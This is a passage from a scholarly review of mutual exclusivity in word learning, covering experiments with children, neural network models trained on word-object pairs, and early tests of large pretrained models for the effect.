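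Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that believing a word is the accepted name for an object is enough for a child to exclude that object. Consistent with this, Le and Barner report that adults and older children excluded the object less often when they had to invent a name themselves, without a pair of options that might have hinted at a right answer.

Le and Barner found a flaw in all of these experiments. When Percy asks for a "bem", he reveals that he knows a name for something. An object with a made-up name is unlikely to be the one he means, and only one other object is on the table. Someone who reasoned perfectly about Percy's knowledge could therefore make the same choice as someone who ignored it.

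They added a third object and had Percy state what he knew. 81 children aged three and a half to almost six and 80 adults watched videos in which Percy said he could name two of his three toys but not the third. While he slept, an actor either taught the real name of one of the two toys he could name or invented a name for it. Percy then woke and asked for a toy by a different name. If the actor had taught the toy's real name, Percy would have used that name to ask for it, so he must want the other toy he can name. If the actor had invented the name, Percy's word could be the real name of either of the two toys he can name.

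Adults chose the newly named toy on 3 percent of trials when the actor had taught its name and on 35 percent when the actor had made it up. The corresponding figures for children were 32 and 43 percent, and chance was 33 percent. The adults had clearly taken Percy's knowledge into account, but perhaps not completely. Someone who relied only on that knowledge would treat the two toys he could name as equally likely and pick the newly named one half the time, more often than the adults did.

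The children's results are less informative. The planned comparison between taught and made-up names narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.061), and the evidence that older children distinguished them more comes only from an exploratory analysis. Le and Barner describe the younger children as egocentric, meaning that they relied on their own knowledge of the names. But a child who did that would avoid the newly named toy in both conditions, and the children as a group chose it no less often than chance in either condition. The task may have been too hard for them, a possibility Le and Barner also raise. Children had to remember which toys Percy could name, and they answered both later memory questions correctly on only 74 percent of trials.

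Le and Barner also compared choices with each person's belief about Percy. Adults chose the newly named toy on 3 percent of trials when they thought he knew its new name and on 35 percent when they thought he didn't. Children chose it on 33 and 44 percent. These beliefs predicted choices slightly better than the type of name did. But the adult percentages are the same when trials are grouped by type of name, so the data barely separate what people believed about Percy from how the toy got its name.

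The Percy experiments are compatible if children think about the speaker sometimes, rather than always or never. People seem to assume that everyone knows the accepted names, and to check what a particular speaker knows when that speaker's ignorance is obvious. This check can change the outcome in adults and perhaps in older preschoolers, but the 90 percent figure for made-up names makes it unlikely that exclusion depends on this check.

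### Ruling out the ball before choosing the whisk

A rule about names and reasoning about the speaker each give the child a reason to reject the ball. Halberda proposed in 2006 that the child then settles on the whisk by disjunctive syllogism: A or B, not A, therefore B.

Halberda's evidence came from eye movements. Three- and four-year-olds and adults who were already looking at the new object (a whisk, say) when they heard a new word like "dax" glanced at the familiar object and then back, as if to reject it before choosing the new one. Researchers call this a double check. People who matched the word directly to the new object would have had no reason to look away.

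Halberda had earlier found that 14-month-olds look at the car when they hear "dax". Under the proposal, these infants may start by considering the car and fail to move on from it. Mather (2013), in *Bootstrapping the early lexicon*, objects that this does not explain how infants learn to exclude the car in the first place.

*Young Children and Adults Use Reasoning by Exclusion* (Bleijlevens and Behne, 2024) compares three ways a child might choose a whisk over a familiar ball. A child who merely avoids known objects would have no reason to look back at the ball. A child who thinks "maybe the ball, maybe the whisk" would look back, and would favour the whisk more strongly as the ball became less likely. A child who uses the full syllogism would also look back, and would then be certain that the answer was the whisk. This double check doesn't prove that a child is using logic, because eye movements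 do not distinguish a child who is certain from one who merely thinks the whisk more likely. In either case, it is part of how the child chooses and doesn't explain why the child rejects the ball.

### The pull of new things

In nearly every familiar-novel trial, the object without a name is also the newer one, so Mather argues that novelty might guide the choice. Even very young infants prefer to look at new things, and outside the laboratory it may be easier to notice a new object than to recall the names of everything in sight.

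In a 2011 experiment by Horst and colleagues, two-year-olds heard a new word and chose among several objects they could not name, some of which they had seen shortly before. They chose the completely new object. They could not have ruled out the others by name, since they had no names for them. But they may have picked the newest object because they wanted to look at it. To control for this, Mather and Plunkett (2012) measured how much 22-month-olds shifted their gaze after the word began. When the screen showed a familiar object, a recently seen unknown object and a new object, the infants shifted their gaze towards the new one. When Mather and Plunkett removed the familiar object, leaving only the two unknown ones, the shift appeared on the third trial but not overall.

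Bleijlevens and Behne noticed another problem with some of these studies, which was that the same voice introduced the recently seen object without naming it and later used the new word. Children could have reasoned that a speaker who meant the first object would have named it earlier. Their online study tested 75 German-speaking children aged two and three and 112 adults. The recently seen objects drifted across the screen to music for 32 seconds each, with no speaker present. A cartoon bear then appeared and asked for "the modi". Half the design was the classic test, with a familiar object (a car or flower) beside an unknown one, and the other half paired a recently seen unknown object with a completely new one.

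Children and adults chose the unknown object well above chance in the classic test. When the two objects differed only in novelty, both groups chose at random, and the children's looking showed no preference either. Children made more double checks in the classic test than when the speaker asked for a familiar object by name, and the difference became reliable at about 2.4 years. With two unknown objects, they made no more double checks than usual. Adults in the classic test mostly gave reasons for rejecting the car or flower, while adults who had seen two unknown objects mostly gave reasons for the one they chose or said they had guessed.

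This is good evidence that a small difference in novelty is not enough from the age of two, though a larger one might be. An object that a child first saw a few minutes ago is still fairly new, whereas a car or a ball may have been around for most of the child's life. Novelty may also matter more in infancy. Mather notes that infants respond to the newness of objects and words at 10 months and suggests that exclusion could grow out of this. By two, however, the context of a conversation can also lead children to exclude a new object that has no name, as Grassmann, Stracke and Tomasello (2009) showed in *Two-year-olds exclude novel objects as potential referents of novel words*.

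### A habit learned from the vocabulary

Children might also learn to exclude named objects. A child who has learned that a cup is called "cup", a shoe "shoe" and a dog "dog" could come to expect each new thing to have one name. If so, no inborn rule is needed, and exclusion should get stronger as the child learns more such names.

Exclusion becomes much more reliable between 18 and 24 months, when vocabulary is also growing quickly. Rocha-Hidalgo and colleagues cite figures for American children learning English, whose median vocabulary rises from 91 words to 423 over those six months. Lewis and colleagues conclude that experience with language is probably one cause of the improvement in exclusion. But under almost any explanation, a larger vocabulary, and the firmer grasp of words like "ball" that comes with it, would help children exclude named objects.

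Bilingual and trilingual infants exclude named objects less than monolingual infants do, and The American Scholar's *A Dog With Two Names?* presents this as support for the view that exclusion is a learned habit. But there is no difference at three years, which counts against the simplest version of that view. The view could still hold if bilingual children learn separately for each language that an object has one everyday word, as a banana does in English. They would then need to keep track of which language each word belongs to, and would probably learn the pattern later because they hear less of each language. That would fit a delay in infancy that disappears by three, but nobody has yet shown that this is the reason for it.

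### Competition between associations

McMurray, Horst and Samuelson proposed in 2012 that exclusion comes from competition between learned associations and needs no rule or inference. In their account, a child gradually associates words with objects. By the time the child hears "dax", the ball is strongly associated with "ball", while the whisk is not strongly associated with any word. Both objects are candidates for "dax", but the ball's link to its own name competes with any link to the new word. The whisk has no strong competing link, so the child chooses it.

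On this account, children choose an object in the moment but learn its name gradually, over many encounters. A single choice strengthens the link between "dax" and the whisk only slightly, which would explain why Horst and Samuelson's two-year-olds remembered little despite choosing well. It would also explain why children exclude an object more reliably after hearing its name three times than after hearing it once. The account also fits the random choices in Bleijlevens and Behne's novelty test, because neither object had a name to compete with the new one.

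The competition account is also most open to criticism on memory. Bleijlevens and Behne list several studies in which two- and three-year-olds remembered words they had matched by exclusion, so choosing and learning may be less separate than Horst and Samuelson's experiment suggests. Associations between words and objects also do not explain Le and Barner's experiment, in which adults heard one name for one toy in both conditions but treated it differently depending on where the name came from. Toddlers could still begin with competition and use knowledge about speakers later.

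### Stress on the new word

All these explanations attribute exclusion to something in the child. Brody, Feiman and Aravind (2024), in *Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?*, suggest that the cause is in the sentence itself. Linguists use the term *focus* for emphasis that signals a contrast. Stressing "ball" in "I gave Ann the ball" suggests that Ann did not get the whisk, while stressing "Ann" suggests that somebody else did not get the ball.

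Brody, Aravind and Feiman (2022), in *Information-structural constraints on mutual exclusivity inferences*, describe how this could produce the effect. Suppose an experimenter says "Look at the car. Now look at the dax" and stresses "dax". The stress leads the child to look for something that contrasts with "dax", and the only candidate is "car", so "dax" cannot be another name for the car. Without the stress, English listeners take "dax" to refer to something already mentioned, in this case the car. Earlier experimenters had not varied the stress systematically. Brody and colleagues suspect that those experimenters usually stressed the new word, because English speakers do so when they first mention a thing.

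MIT's *Your child, the sophisticated language learner* (2024) describes three experiments in which 106 two-year-olds watched a cartoon fox name one of two objects and then ask them to point. In the first experiment, the fox pointed to "the blicket" and then asked for "the toy", a word that could apply to either object. When the fox stressed "toy", 89 percent of the children took it to mean the other object, compared with 24 percent without stress. The other experiments used words that no child could have heard, such as "wug". Children chose the unnamed object 87 percent of the time when the word was stressed, and the named object 71 percent of the time when it was not.

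Baguley, Cahoon and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on "Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?"*, repeated the calculations with the original data and got the same results. The main findings held when they controlled for age and gender, used other statistical models, and removed the children whose data most influenced the results. Two of their analyses gave somewhat stronger effects. They tested no new children, so it is still an open question whether another laboratory would find the same.

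The finding would also explain how children come to accept overlapping names such as "rabbit" and "bunny". Feiman thinks adults who treat the two words as compatible will naturally say the second one without stress, and the child will accept it.

Aravind draws a stronger conclusion, that children have no built-in bias towards exclusion, but the data don't establish this. The researchers themselves say that an unstressed word is not neutral, because it signals that its meaning has already come up. Children who choose the named object after hearing an unstressed word may be following that signal even though they would exclude the object by default. Testing the default would require a sentence that signals neither contrast nor repetition, and spoken English may not have one.

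Stress also explains some tasks better than others. In many familiar-novel trials nobody says "ball" before asking for the dax, so the child would have to supply the contrasting word. It is also unclear how stress alone could make children treat "pewter" differently for a cup and for tongs, unless the experimenters happened to pronounce it differently. The children in Brody's study were two, which is surprisingly young. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* reports that estimates of when children begin to use intonation to mark such distinctions range from three to six years, although Brody's children only had to understand the stress, not produce it.

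### What a learner needs, and what a transcript contains

The explanations differ in what a learner has to represent, and therefore in what a learner could take from written text alone.

| Explanation | What the learner must represent | What a written transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about names | Objects, and which of them have names | The names but not the objects |
| Reasoning about the speaker | A speaker, and the words that speaker knows | The speaker's words, with occasional remarks about not knowing a name |
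| Elimination | The candidates, and grounds for rejecting one | Only those candidates that somebody mentions |
| Novelty | How familiar each object is | How often and how recently each word occurs |
| Learned habit | Which words in a vocabulary share a referent | Words and their contexts, from which a learner would have to infer shared referents |
| Competition | The strength of each link between a word and an object | Links between words only |
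| Emphasis | Stress, and the word it contrasts with | The earlier word, but usually not the stress |

Every entry in the last column is incomplete, some more than others. The objects themselves are missing entirely. A transcript may contain "ball" twenty times without showing whether the speaker meant one ball or twenty, and a learner who can't tell can't check whether each object has one name. But some sentences, such as "A poodle is a type of dog", state directly that two names can apply to the same object.

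Text preserves some evidence about speakers. Le and Barner mention parents who say "I don't know what this is" or who show doubt by asking "You think it's a bike?" Such remarks are fairly rare, and a transcript leaves out the speaker's face and gestures. The four- and five-year-olds tested by Kalashnikova and colleagues had trouble accepting overlapping names when they could hear but not see the speaker, and text lacks the voice as well.

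English spelling doesn't ordinarily show whether a speaker stressed "the dax", so a transcript loses the cue that decided the choices of Brody's two-year-olds. Other languages mark focus by moving a word or adding a particle, and a transcript would preserve both. If Brody and colleagues are right, a learner with only text would have a better chance of finding the signal for exclusion in one of those languages than in English.

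## Neural networks trained on words paired with objects

Transcripts contain no objects, so researchers have looked for mutual exclusivity in neural networks by training them on words paired with objects, represented by anything from bare symbols to photographs. Some of these networks show the opposite of children's bias, and others show a version of it.

### A hundred words and a hundred objects

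Gandhi and Lake used about the simplest network on which the test can be run. It has 100 input units, one for each word, and 100 output units, one for each object. To present a word, they set its input unit to 1 and all the others to 0. The network converts this input into an embedding, passes the embedding through a further layer in some versions, and gives each object a probability, with the 100 probabilities adding up to 1. They paired the words and objects at random, one to one, then trained the network on 90 pairs and held out the other 10.

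Nothing in the training data shows which of the held-out objects "dax" refers to. The data do show that every object has exactly one name, which makes the 10 unused objects the only sensible candidates. The score therefore gives credit for any of them:

ME score = (1 / |D′|) × Σₓ Σᵧ P(y | x)

Here D′ is the set of held-out pairs, x runs over the held-out words and y over the held-out objects. The score is the total probability that the network gives to the 10 held-out objects when it receives a held-out word, averaged over the 10 held-out words. A learner that had picked up the one-to-one pattern would score 1. An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly and scores about 0.1.

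Gandhi and Lake trained more than 400 networks with different layers, learning rates, training algorithms and safeguards against overfitting. Nearly all of them moved probability away from the held-out objects as they learned the familiar pairs. In one representative case, the held-out objects ended up with a total probability of 0.01, an average of 0.001 each, compared with 0.011 for each familiar object. In a choice between a familiar ball and a held-out whisk, this network would typically favour the ball by 11 to 1, a preference similar to that of Halberda's 14-month-olds.

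The networks failed to learn the pattern even from thousands of one-to-one pairs. Gandhi and Lake also tried recurrent networks, which read a sequence of words and produce a sequence of objects. These learned their training pairs perfectly, but their ME score fell to zero within a few training iterations.

### Why training pushes unused outputs down

The cause lies in what the training rewards. Like most classifiers, these networks learn by maximising likelihood, which means raising the log-probability of the correct object for each training word. The network computes a raw score z for each object and converts the scores into probabilities:

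P(object k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss is −log P(correct object). Its slope with respect to the score zₖ is P(k) − 1 if object k is correct and P(k) if it is not. Training moves each score against its slope, so training on a word raises the score of its object and lowers the other 99 scores.

The ball's score falls a little when the training word is "cup" or "shoe" and rises a lot when the word is "ball". The whisk is never the correct answer, so its score only falls, by smaller amounts as its probability approaches zero. The network uses the same connections for all words, so the ones that lower the whisk's score also lower it for "dax", because training has not adjusted that word's embedding to counteract them.

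Gandhi and Lake suggest that the same problem affects any classifier that learns by maximising likelihood, including decision trees. One group of networks, trained with a penalty for overconfident predictions, avoided the problem only in that their ME score stayed where it had been before training. These networks had not learned to exclude anything, and they were also less certain about the words they had learned.

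This tendency hurts accuracy when new categories keep arriving. Gandhi and Lake trained a classifier on photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, showing some categories far more often than others, as happens in ordinary life. After about 9,000 images, the classifier gave a combined probability of less than 5 percent to the categories it had not yet encountered. But more than 5 percent of incoming images belonged to such categories until about 112,000 images had been shown. In a similar experiment with handwritten characters, the researchers told the classifier whenever an image came from a new category and raised the scores of all unseen categories in response, which reduced its errors on the new categories.

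Gandhi and Lake cite earlier work by Lake in which a neural network made the inference after being explicitly trained to, so these results don't show that neural networks are incapable of exclusion. Their own networks were also limited in a particular way. For each word, the probabilities of the 100 objects add up to 1, which makes objects compete for a word but creates no competition between words for an object. As a result, being the answer to "ball" doesn't make the ball a less likely answer to "dax".

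### Making words compete for objects

Gulordava, Brochhagen and Boleda (2020), in *Deep daxes*, varied this competition directly. Their network represents each word and each object as a list of 200 numbers and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. During training, the network receives several words and objects together, with no indication of which belong to which, and treats every combination as a possible match.

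For each such pair, training raises the cosine and lowers the cosine of a randomly drawn mismatch. The mismatch can contain a wrong object or a wrong word, which gives two different losses:

loss over objects = Σ max(0, 1 − cos(word, object) + cos(word, wrong object))

loss over words = Σ max(0, 1 − cos(word, object) + cos(wrong word, object))

A term in the loss is zero when the matched pair's cosine similarity exceeds the mismatched pair's by at least 1. The loss over objects makes the ball and the cup compete for the word "ball", which discourages the network from giving one word several meanings. The loss over words makes "ball" and "cup" compete for the ball, which discourages the network from giving one object several names. This second loss corresponds to Markman's assumption of one label per object. A joint loss adds the two and favours one-to-one pairings.

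Gulordava and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing an object after training. The simpler way is to pick the object with the highest cosine to the word. The alternative starts from the speaker, as in Eve Clark's account, and asks how likely someone would be to use this word for each object. Bayes' rule connects that question to the listener's problem:

P(object | word, scene) ∝ P(word | object, scene) × P(object | scene)

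The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The full rule also divides by the probability of the word in that scene, but this is the same for every object, so it cannot change which object is most probable.

Two simplifying assumptions shorten the right-hand side. Gulordava and colleagues assume that a speaker's word for an object depends only on that object and not on the rest of the scene, so P(word | object, scene) becomes P(word | object). This is not always true, since a speaker who sees two dogs may say "Rottweiler" to make clear which one is meant. They also assume that, before anyone speaks, the speaker is equally likely to mean any object in the scene. P(object | scene) is then a constant and drops out. That assumption fails if the speaker is pointing at something, but it suits many laboratory tasks. What remains is:

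P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object)

The researchers estimate P(word | object) by taking the object's similarity to the word and normalising it over the whole vocabulary. To see why normalising matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary has only three words and normalising means dividing by the column total.

| | Ball | Whisk |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "ball" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Similarity to "cup" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
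| Similarity to "dax" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| P("dax" given the object) | 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 |

"Dax" is equally similar to both objects, so choosing by similarity gives a tie. Bayes' rule favours the whisk by 0.5 to 0.2, or about 71 percent to 29 percent if these are the only two objects present. It does so because "ball" takes up most of the ball's probability, while no word is strongly associated with the whisk. The network therefore favours the whisk without having learned anything about "dax".

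### Symbols and photographs

Gulordava and colleagues tested all six combinations of loss and choice rule on two kinds of data. One was a set of 620 utterances from two CHILDES recordings, with symbols marking which objects were present. They added five invented words and tested each in scenes with one new object and two familiar ones, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The other data set had 29,782 captioned photographs. Dogs were the new object, so training included no correct pairing of a dog with a word such as "puppy" or "collie". Guessing would be right 45 percent of the time. The table gives the share of trials on which the network chose the new object.

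| Competition during training | Symbols, by similarity | Symbols, by Bayes' rule | Photographs, by similarity | Photographs, by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over words and objects | .87 | .90 | .80 | .79 |
| Over objects only | .37 | .80 | .44 | .59 |
| Over words only | .67 | .78 | .54 | .54 |
| Guessing | .33 | .33 | .45 | .45 |

The networks that combined competition over objects with choice by similarity are the closest match to Gandhi and Lake's, and they scored at about chance on both data sets. On the symbols, poor vocabulary doesn't explain this result, because the networks with competition over objects learned the familiar words slightly better than the others did. Children with larger vocabularies exclude more reliably, but these networks showed no exclusion until the researchers changed the choice rule. That change alone raised accuracy from .37 to .80.

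With photographs, which are harder than symbols, competition over words brought accuracy only to .54, and Bayes' rule added nothing. Gulordava and colleagues attribute this to photographs of different objects looking alike, whereas symbols are distinct from the start. Competition over objects teaches the network to tell the photographs apart. The joint loss, which combines competition over words and over objects, reached .80. The networks had also learned the familiar words poorly in this experiment, choosing the right object only 62 to 65 percent of the time, against 42 percent for guessing. This may have weakened exclusion, as partly known words do in children.

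The main weakness of these experiments is that the new words and objects were not entirely new, because Gulordava and colleagues let them appear as mismatches during training. With the loss over words, for example, the network could repeatedly receive "dax" as a *wrong* word for a ball. This resembles telling a child many times that various familiar things are not daxes before asking for the dax. The researchers did this because the new items would otherwise keep their random starting values, but some of the accuracy may come from training the network not to match new items with familiar ones.

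### Words the network has never encountered

Vong and Lake (2022) raised this objection in *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks* and trained two kinds of network without that help, using photographs of unusual objects. Each of the 10 training words appeared six times, and every trial presented two words and two objects. Both kinds of network learned from objects paired with wrong words and words paired with wrong objects, but none of these mismatches included the new items.

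After this training, the networks received a single trial with one new word, one new object and one familiar object. They adjusted their connections on this trial as on any other, so the later test measured what they had learned from an ambiguous scene. This makes it a little closer to a retention test in children than other machine tests are, although there was no delay.

Both networks preferred the new object to a familiar one drawn at random from the training set. This was the easy comparison, since the new object had been present when the new word occurred and the other object usually had not. In the harder comparison, the alternative was the familiar object from the ambiguous trial. The network that compared whole scenes with whole captions chose the new object 75 percent of the time, while the network that scored every word-object pair separately showed no preference.

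Even the 75 percent result depends on the training settings. When Vong and Lake changed the learning rate and the limit on the size of each adjustment, the networks' preferences in the harder comparison varied widely, and neither network consistently favoured the new object. Their other simulations were all less sensitive to these settings.

Vong and Lake also tested whether the networks used mutual exclusivity during learning. In a 2019 experiment by Hendrickson and Perfors, people learned some words about twice as well when a few other words were very common. The researchers attribute this to people quickly learning the common words and then ruling out the objects those words named. Vong and Lake's scene network learned the rarer words equally well with or without very common ones, and the pair-by-pair network did badly in both conditions. The networks reproduced four of seven findings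 about human word learning, and the three they didn't reproduce all involved mutual exclusivity.

### Giving the listener a model of the speaker

Bayes' rule lets a network take account of what the speaker could have said, but Gulordava and colleagues applied it only after training. Ohmer, König and Franke (2020), in *Reinforcement of Semantic Representations in Pragmatic Agents*, made it part of learning as well. Their artificial listeners store a lexicon as a table of numbers, with a row for each object and a column for each word. A literal listener reads down the column for the word it receives and chooses objects in proportion to the numbers there. A pragmatic listener uses the whole table, in three steps:

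literal listener: L(object | word) ∝ lexicon entry

speaker: S(word | object) ∝ L(object | word)⁵

pragmatic listener: P(object | word) ∝ S(word | object)

These steps are a version of the Rational Speech Act model, which puts Grice's ideas about conversation into equations. The fifth power represents a speaker who strongly prefers the word a literal listener would understand best.

Suppose there are three objects, a ball, a cup and a whisk, and the listener has learned "ball" and "cup" but not "dax". A literal listener who hears "dax" gives each object a probability of one third. The speaker in the model would almost never use "dax" for the ball, because "ball" works nearly every time and "dax" gets a weight of (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004. For the whisk, "dax" is the only word with any chance of success. The pragmatic listener therefore chooses the whisk about 99 percent of the time.

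Ohmer and colleagues measured exclusion with an index that is 0 if the listener picks new objects at the chance rate and 1 if it always picks them. They trained listeners with 3 or 10 objects and left one or two words out of training. Pragmatic listeners scored 1, while literal listeners scored 0 because training never updated the columns for the missing words.

The researchers then switched the reasoning on or off after training. Listeners that had learned literally but reasoned at the test scored at least 0.99. Listeners that had reasoned during training but read the table literally at the test still scored between 0.42 and 0.54. When a pragmatic listener correctly matches "ball" with the ball, the update also strengthens the links between the other words and the other objects, so the effect of the reasoning remains in the lexicon. This matters for the debate about children, because a child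 whose vocabulary seems to follow a rule about names could have acquired that pattern by thinking about speakers.

In a further experiment, a speaker and a listener had to develop a shared language from scratch. Literal pairs had the lowest possible score on the index, meaning the listener essentially never chose a new object when the speaker tried to describe one. Pragmatic pairs scored between 0.84 and 0.99.

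In *Mutual Exclusivity in Pragmatic Agents* (2021), the same three researchers extended the approach from a table with at most 10 objects to a deep network that processes photographs. They describe it as the first deep network to show the effect without indirect access to the test items during training.

### Spoken words

A new written word starts with an arbitrary embedding in all these networks, but a network that has learned to process speech can represent an unfamiliar spoken word based on how similar it sounds to familiar ones.

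In *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, Nortje, Oneață and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match recordings of single words with photographs for 13 familiar classes, such as dog, clock and umbrella. They then tested it on 20 other classes, including guitar, cup and piano. On each trial, the network received a new spoken word and two pictures, one of a familiar object and one of a new object, and chose the picture it scored as more similar to the word.

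The researchers compared four versions of the network. In one, the part that processes images had already learned from a large set of unlabelled photographs. In another, the part that processes sound had already learned from unlabelled speech. A third had both kinds of earlier training, and a fourth had neither. This earlier training stands in for what infants learn by looking and listening before they acquire words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 50%.

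| Earlier training | Familiar word, two familiar objects | New word, familiar and new object | New word, two new objects | Familiar word, familiar and new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 57.3 | 51.1 | 69.7 |
| Images only | 85.9 | 59.3 | 48.7 | 86.9 |
| Speech only | 75.8 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 70.9 |
| Images and speech | 83.2 | 60.3 | 49.9 | 82.9 |

The third column shows how often each version chose the new object in the mutual exclusivity test. All four did so more often than chance, with scores from 55.9 to 60.3 percent. Experience with images strengthened the effect, while experience with speech alone slightly weakened it.

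Several artefacts could produce scores like these. The training photographs show whole scenes, so the network might learn something about cups from a cup in the background of a cat picture. If it did, it should also be able to find the cup when both objects are new. The scores for two new objects are all close to 50, although the version without earlier training did slightly better than chance. For three of the four versions, the exclusion score was reliably higher than the score with two new objects. The difference was not statistically significant for the version with speech experience only, so its result is the least secure.

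When given a familiar word, the network chose the familiar object 70 to 87 percent of the time (last column), which rules out a preference for new pictures whatever the word. In another check, the new word did not match the new object. For example, the network heard the new word "ball" and had to choose between a familiar elephant and a new guitar. It still chose the new object on 53 to 59 percent of trials. Exclusion predicts this choice because the elephant already has a name.

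### Where new words end up

Nortje and colleagues explain the effect by how training arranges words and pictures in the network's embedding space. Training draws the words and pictures of each familiar class together and pushes different classes apart. The space can be imagined as a circle, with the familiar classes in tight clusters around the edge and new words and new pictures scattered around the middle. A new word is then closer to a new picture than to a typical familiar cluster.

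Consistent with this, the measured similarities were highest between a familiar word and its own object and lowest between a familiar word and a different familiar object. Similarities for new words fell in between, and new words were on average more similar to new pictures than to familiar ones. This pattern was absent before training, so learning the 13 familiar classes had also reorganised the space for classes the network had never encountered.

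The effect varies from word to word because it depends on where each word's embedding falls. When the new word was "bus" and the familiar picture showed a boat, the network chose the boat 91 percent of the time. "Bus" and "boat" begin with the same sound, and the network gave them similar embeddings. The effect also reversed for some words with no such resemblance, such as "nautilus" paired with an elephant.

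The network therefore resembles children only loosely. Children apply mutual exclusivity far more reliably and improve with age, whereas the network's effect was strongest early in training and then declined somewhat. Nothing in the geometry represents whether an object has a name. The unnamed objects were also missing from the word-learning phase, so matching new sounds to new sights would produce the same scores. Mather raised the same possibility about infants.

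### Two languages

In *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models*, Oneață, Nortje and colleagues (2025) used a similar design to study bilingualism. They replaced the components that process images and speech with stronger ones and trained each network on one or two languages from English, French and Dutch. Each bilingual network learned two spoken names for each of the 13 familiar classes, such as "umbrella" and "paraplu". All the networks chose correctly between familiar objects at least 98 percent of the time, so poor learning of the familiar words could not explain differences in their mutual exclusivity bias.

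| Training | Tested in English | Tested in French | Tested in Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test language only | 66.2 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| With English added | – | 66.8 | 63.5 |
| With French added | 65.7 | – | 65.7 |
| With Dutch added | 63.5 | 69.4 | – |

Monolingual networks chose the new object on 66 to 68 percent of trials, more often than the earlier networks did. Adding a second language lowered this percentage in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the French-Dutch network, which chose the new object on 69.4 percent of trials in French, compared with 67.6 percent for the French-only network. The standard errors range from 0.9 to 2.1 points, so several of these differences are too small to mean much on their own.

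Oneață and colleagues repeated the comparisons with smaller and larger networks, making 18 in all. The effect was apparently weaker in the bilingual networks in 15 of these, significantly so in nine. The preprint describes the effect in these 15 comparisons as stronger in the bilingual networks, but this appears to be a mistake, because the abstract describes a generally weaker effect in those networks and the scores above agree.

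In the bilingual networks, the familiar pictures lay closer together. The researchers tentatively suggest that this left less room between the clusters and made new objects easier to confuse with familiar ones. But exclusion depends on the distances between words and pictures, and this analysis measured only how widely the pictures and the words were spread separately.

The bilingual networks also placed the two names for each familiar object in nearly the same region, even when they sounded nothing alike, as with "horse" and "paard". A simple procedure could find a familiar word's translation from its embedding more than 97 percent of the time. The networks had thus learned two names for every familiar object and still tended to choose the unnamed object for a new word, so exclusion in these networks doesn't require each object to have only one name.

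Oneață and colleagues regard the overall pattern as consistent with the findings on bilingual children, but those findings are mixed, so many patterns would be consistent with them. The dissertation *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling*, by contrast, concludes that multilingual training did not affect exclusion in its own network in the way that researchers have observed in people.

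### Why objects alone are not enough

All these networks had objects to choose from, yet they ranged from almost always avoiding unnamed objects to almost always preferring them. The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Gulordava and colleagues' experiment with symbols, which kept the utterances and objects the same throughout. When the network chose by similarity, using wrong words instead of wrong objects as negative examples in the loss raised accuracy from .37 to .67. The result therefore depends on whether training makes words or objects compete, as well as on the presence of objects.

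Competition between words is not sufficient either. In Vong and Lake's networks, only words that occurred in training competed, and the new word had a random embedding. The more successful networks connected the new word to what they had already learned. Gulordava and colleagues used "dax" as a wrong answer during training, the speech networks represented the new word by its sound, and Ohmer and colleagues' listeners compared it with the words a speaker would have used instead. A lack of referents may partly explain why a text-only model fails to show mutual exclusivity, but networks with referents can fail too.

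## Tests of large pretrained models

The networks in those experiments learned only from data the researchers chose, so the researchers knew exactly how new "dax" was to each network. By the time an outside experimenter tests a large pretrained model, its developers have already trained it on a vast amount of text, and often on images too. The experimenter can usually do little more than write a prompt and examine the answer.

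A large pretrained model can name whisks, funnels and dulcimers, so an odd household object can no longer serve as the unnamed object in a test. The new word appears in the prompt, and the model's weights are frozen, so it has to combine the prompt with what it learned earlier. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### Invented words that are no longer new

"Dax", "wug" and "blicket" occur in decades of published papers, so they may not be new to a pretrained model. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Comparing Machines and Children*, when they turned twelve experiments with children into text for LaMDA, a Google model. Some of the experiments used "blicket", and LaMDA's replies cited published blicket papers, so the researchers changed the word to "Zerpda". When they then asked which objects were Zerpdas, LaMDA's answer was a bright blue wig.

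In a test of mutual exclusivity, this kind of leak would probably make a model look more like a child. Papers on word learning typically call the strange object a "dax", so a model could pick the whisk because it has learned that association, not because the ball already has a name.

Using a newly invented string of letters helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that practically every short string of Latin letters occurs somewhere on the internet. Even an unused string may split into tokens that the model associates with other words. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) avoids both problems by using an artificial tag instead of a pronounceable word. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) instead relies less on any single word, running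 each experiment with 11 different invented verbs on every model except BERT, which received a new token.

Contamination doesn't always change the result. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT matches round-sounding invented words with round shapes. Even without six well-known examples such as "maluma" and "takete", ChatGPT judged round-sounding words to be round 80 percent of the time and spiky-sounding words to be round 58 percent of the time. *COMPS* (2022) replaced its invented words with random strings, and models gave the same answer 93 percent of the time when a test involved one new concept, but were less consistent when it involved several. The choice of invented words may therefore matter more in a novel-novel trial, which needs two of them, than in a familiar-novel trial.

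### Finding the dax in a picture

*MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. Several of the same researchers released a forerunner in 2023, *Low-shot Object Learning with Mutual Exclusivity Bias*, a dataset in which a model must match a category label to an unknown object and then recognise other members of the category.

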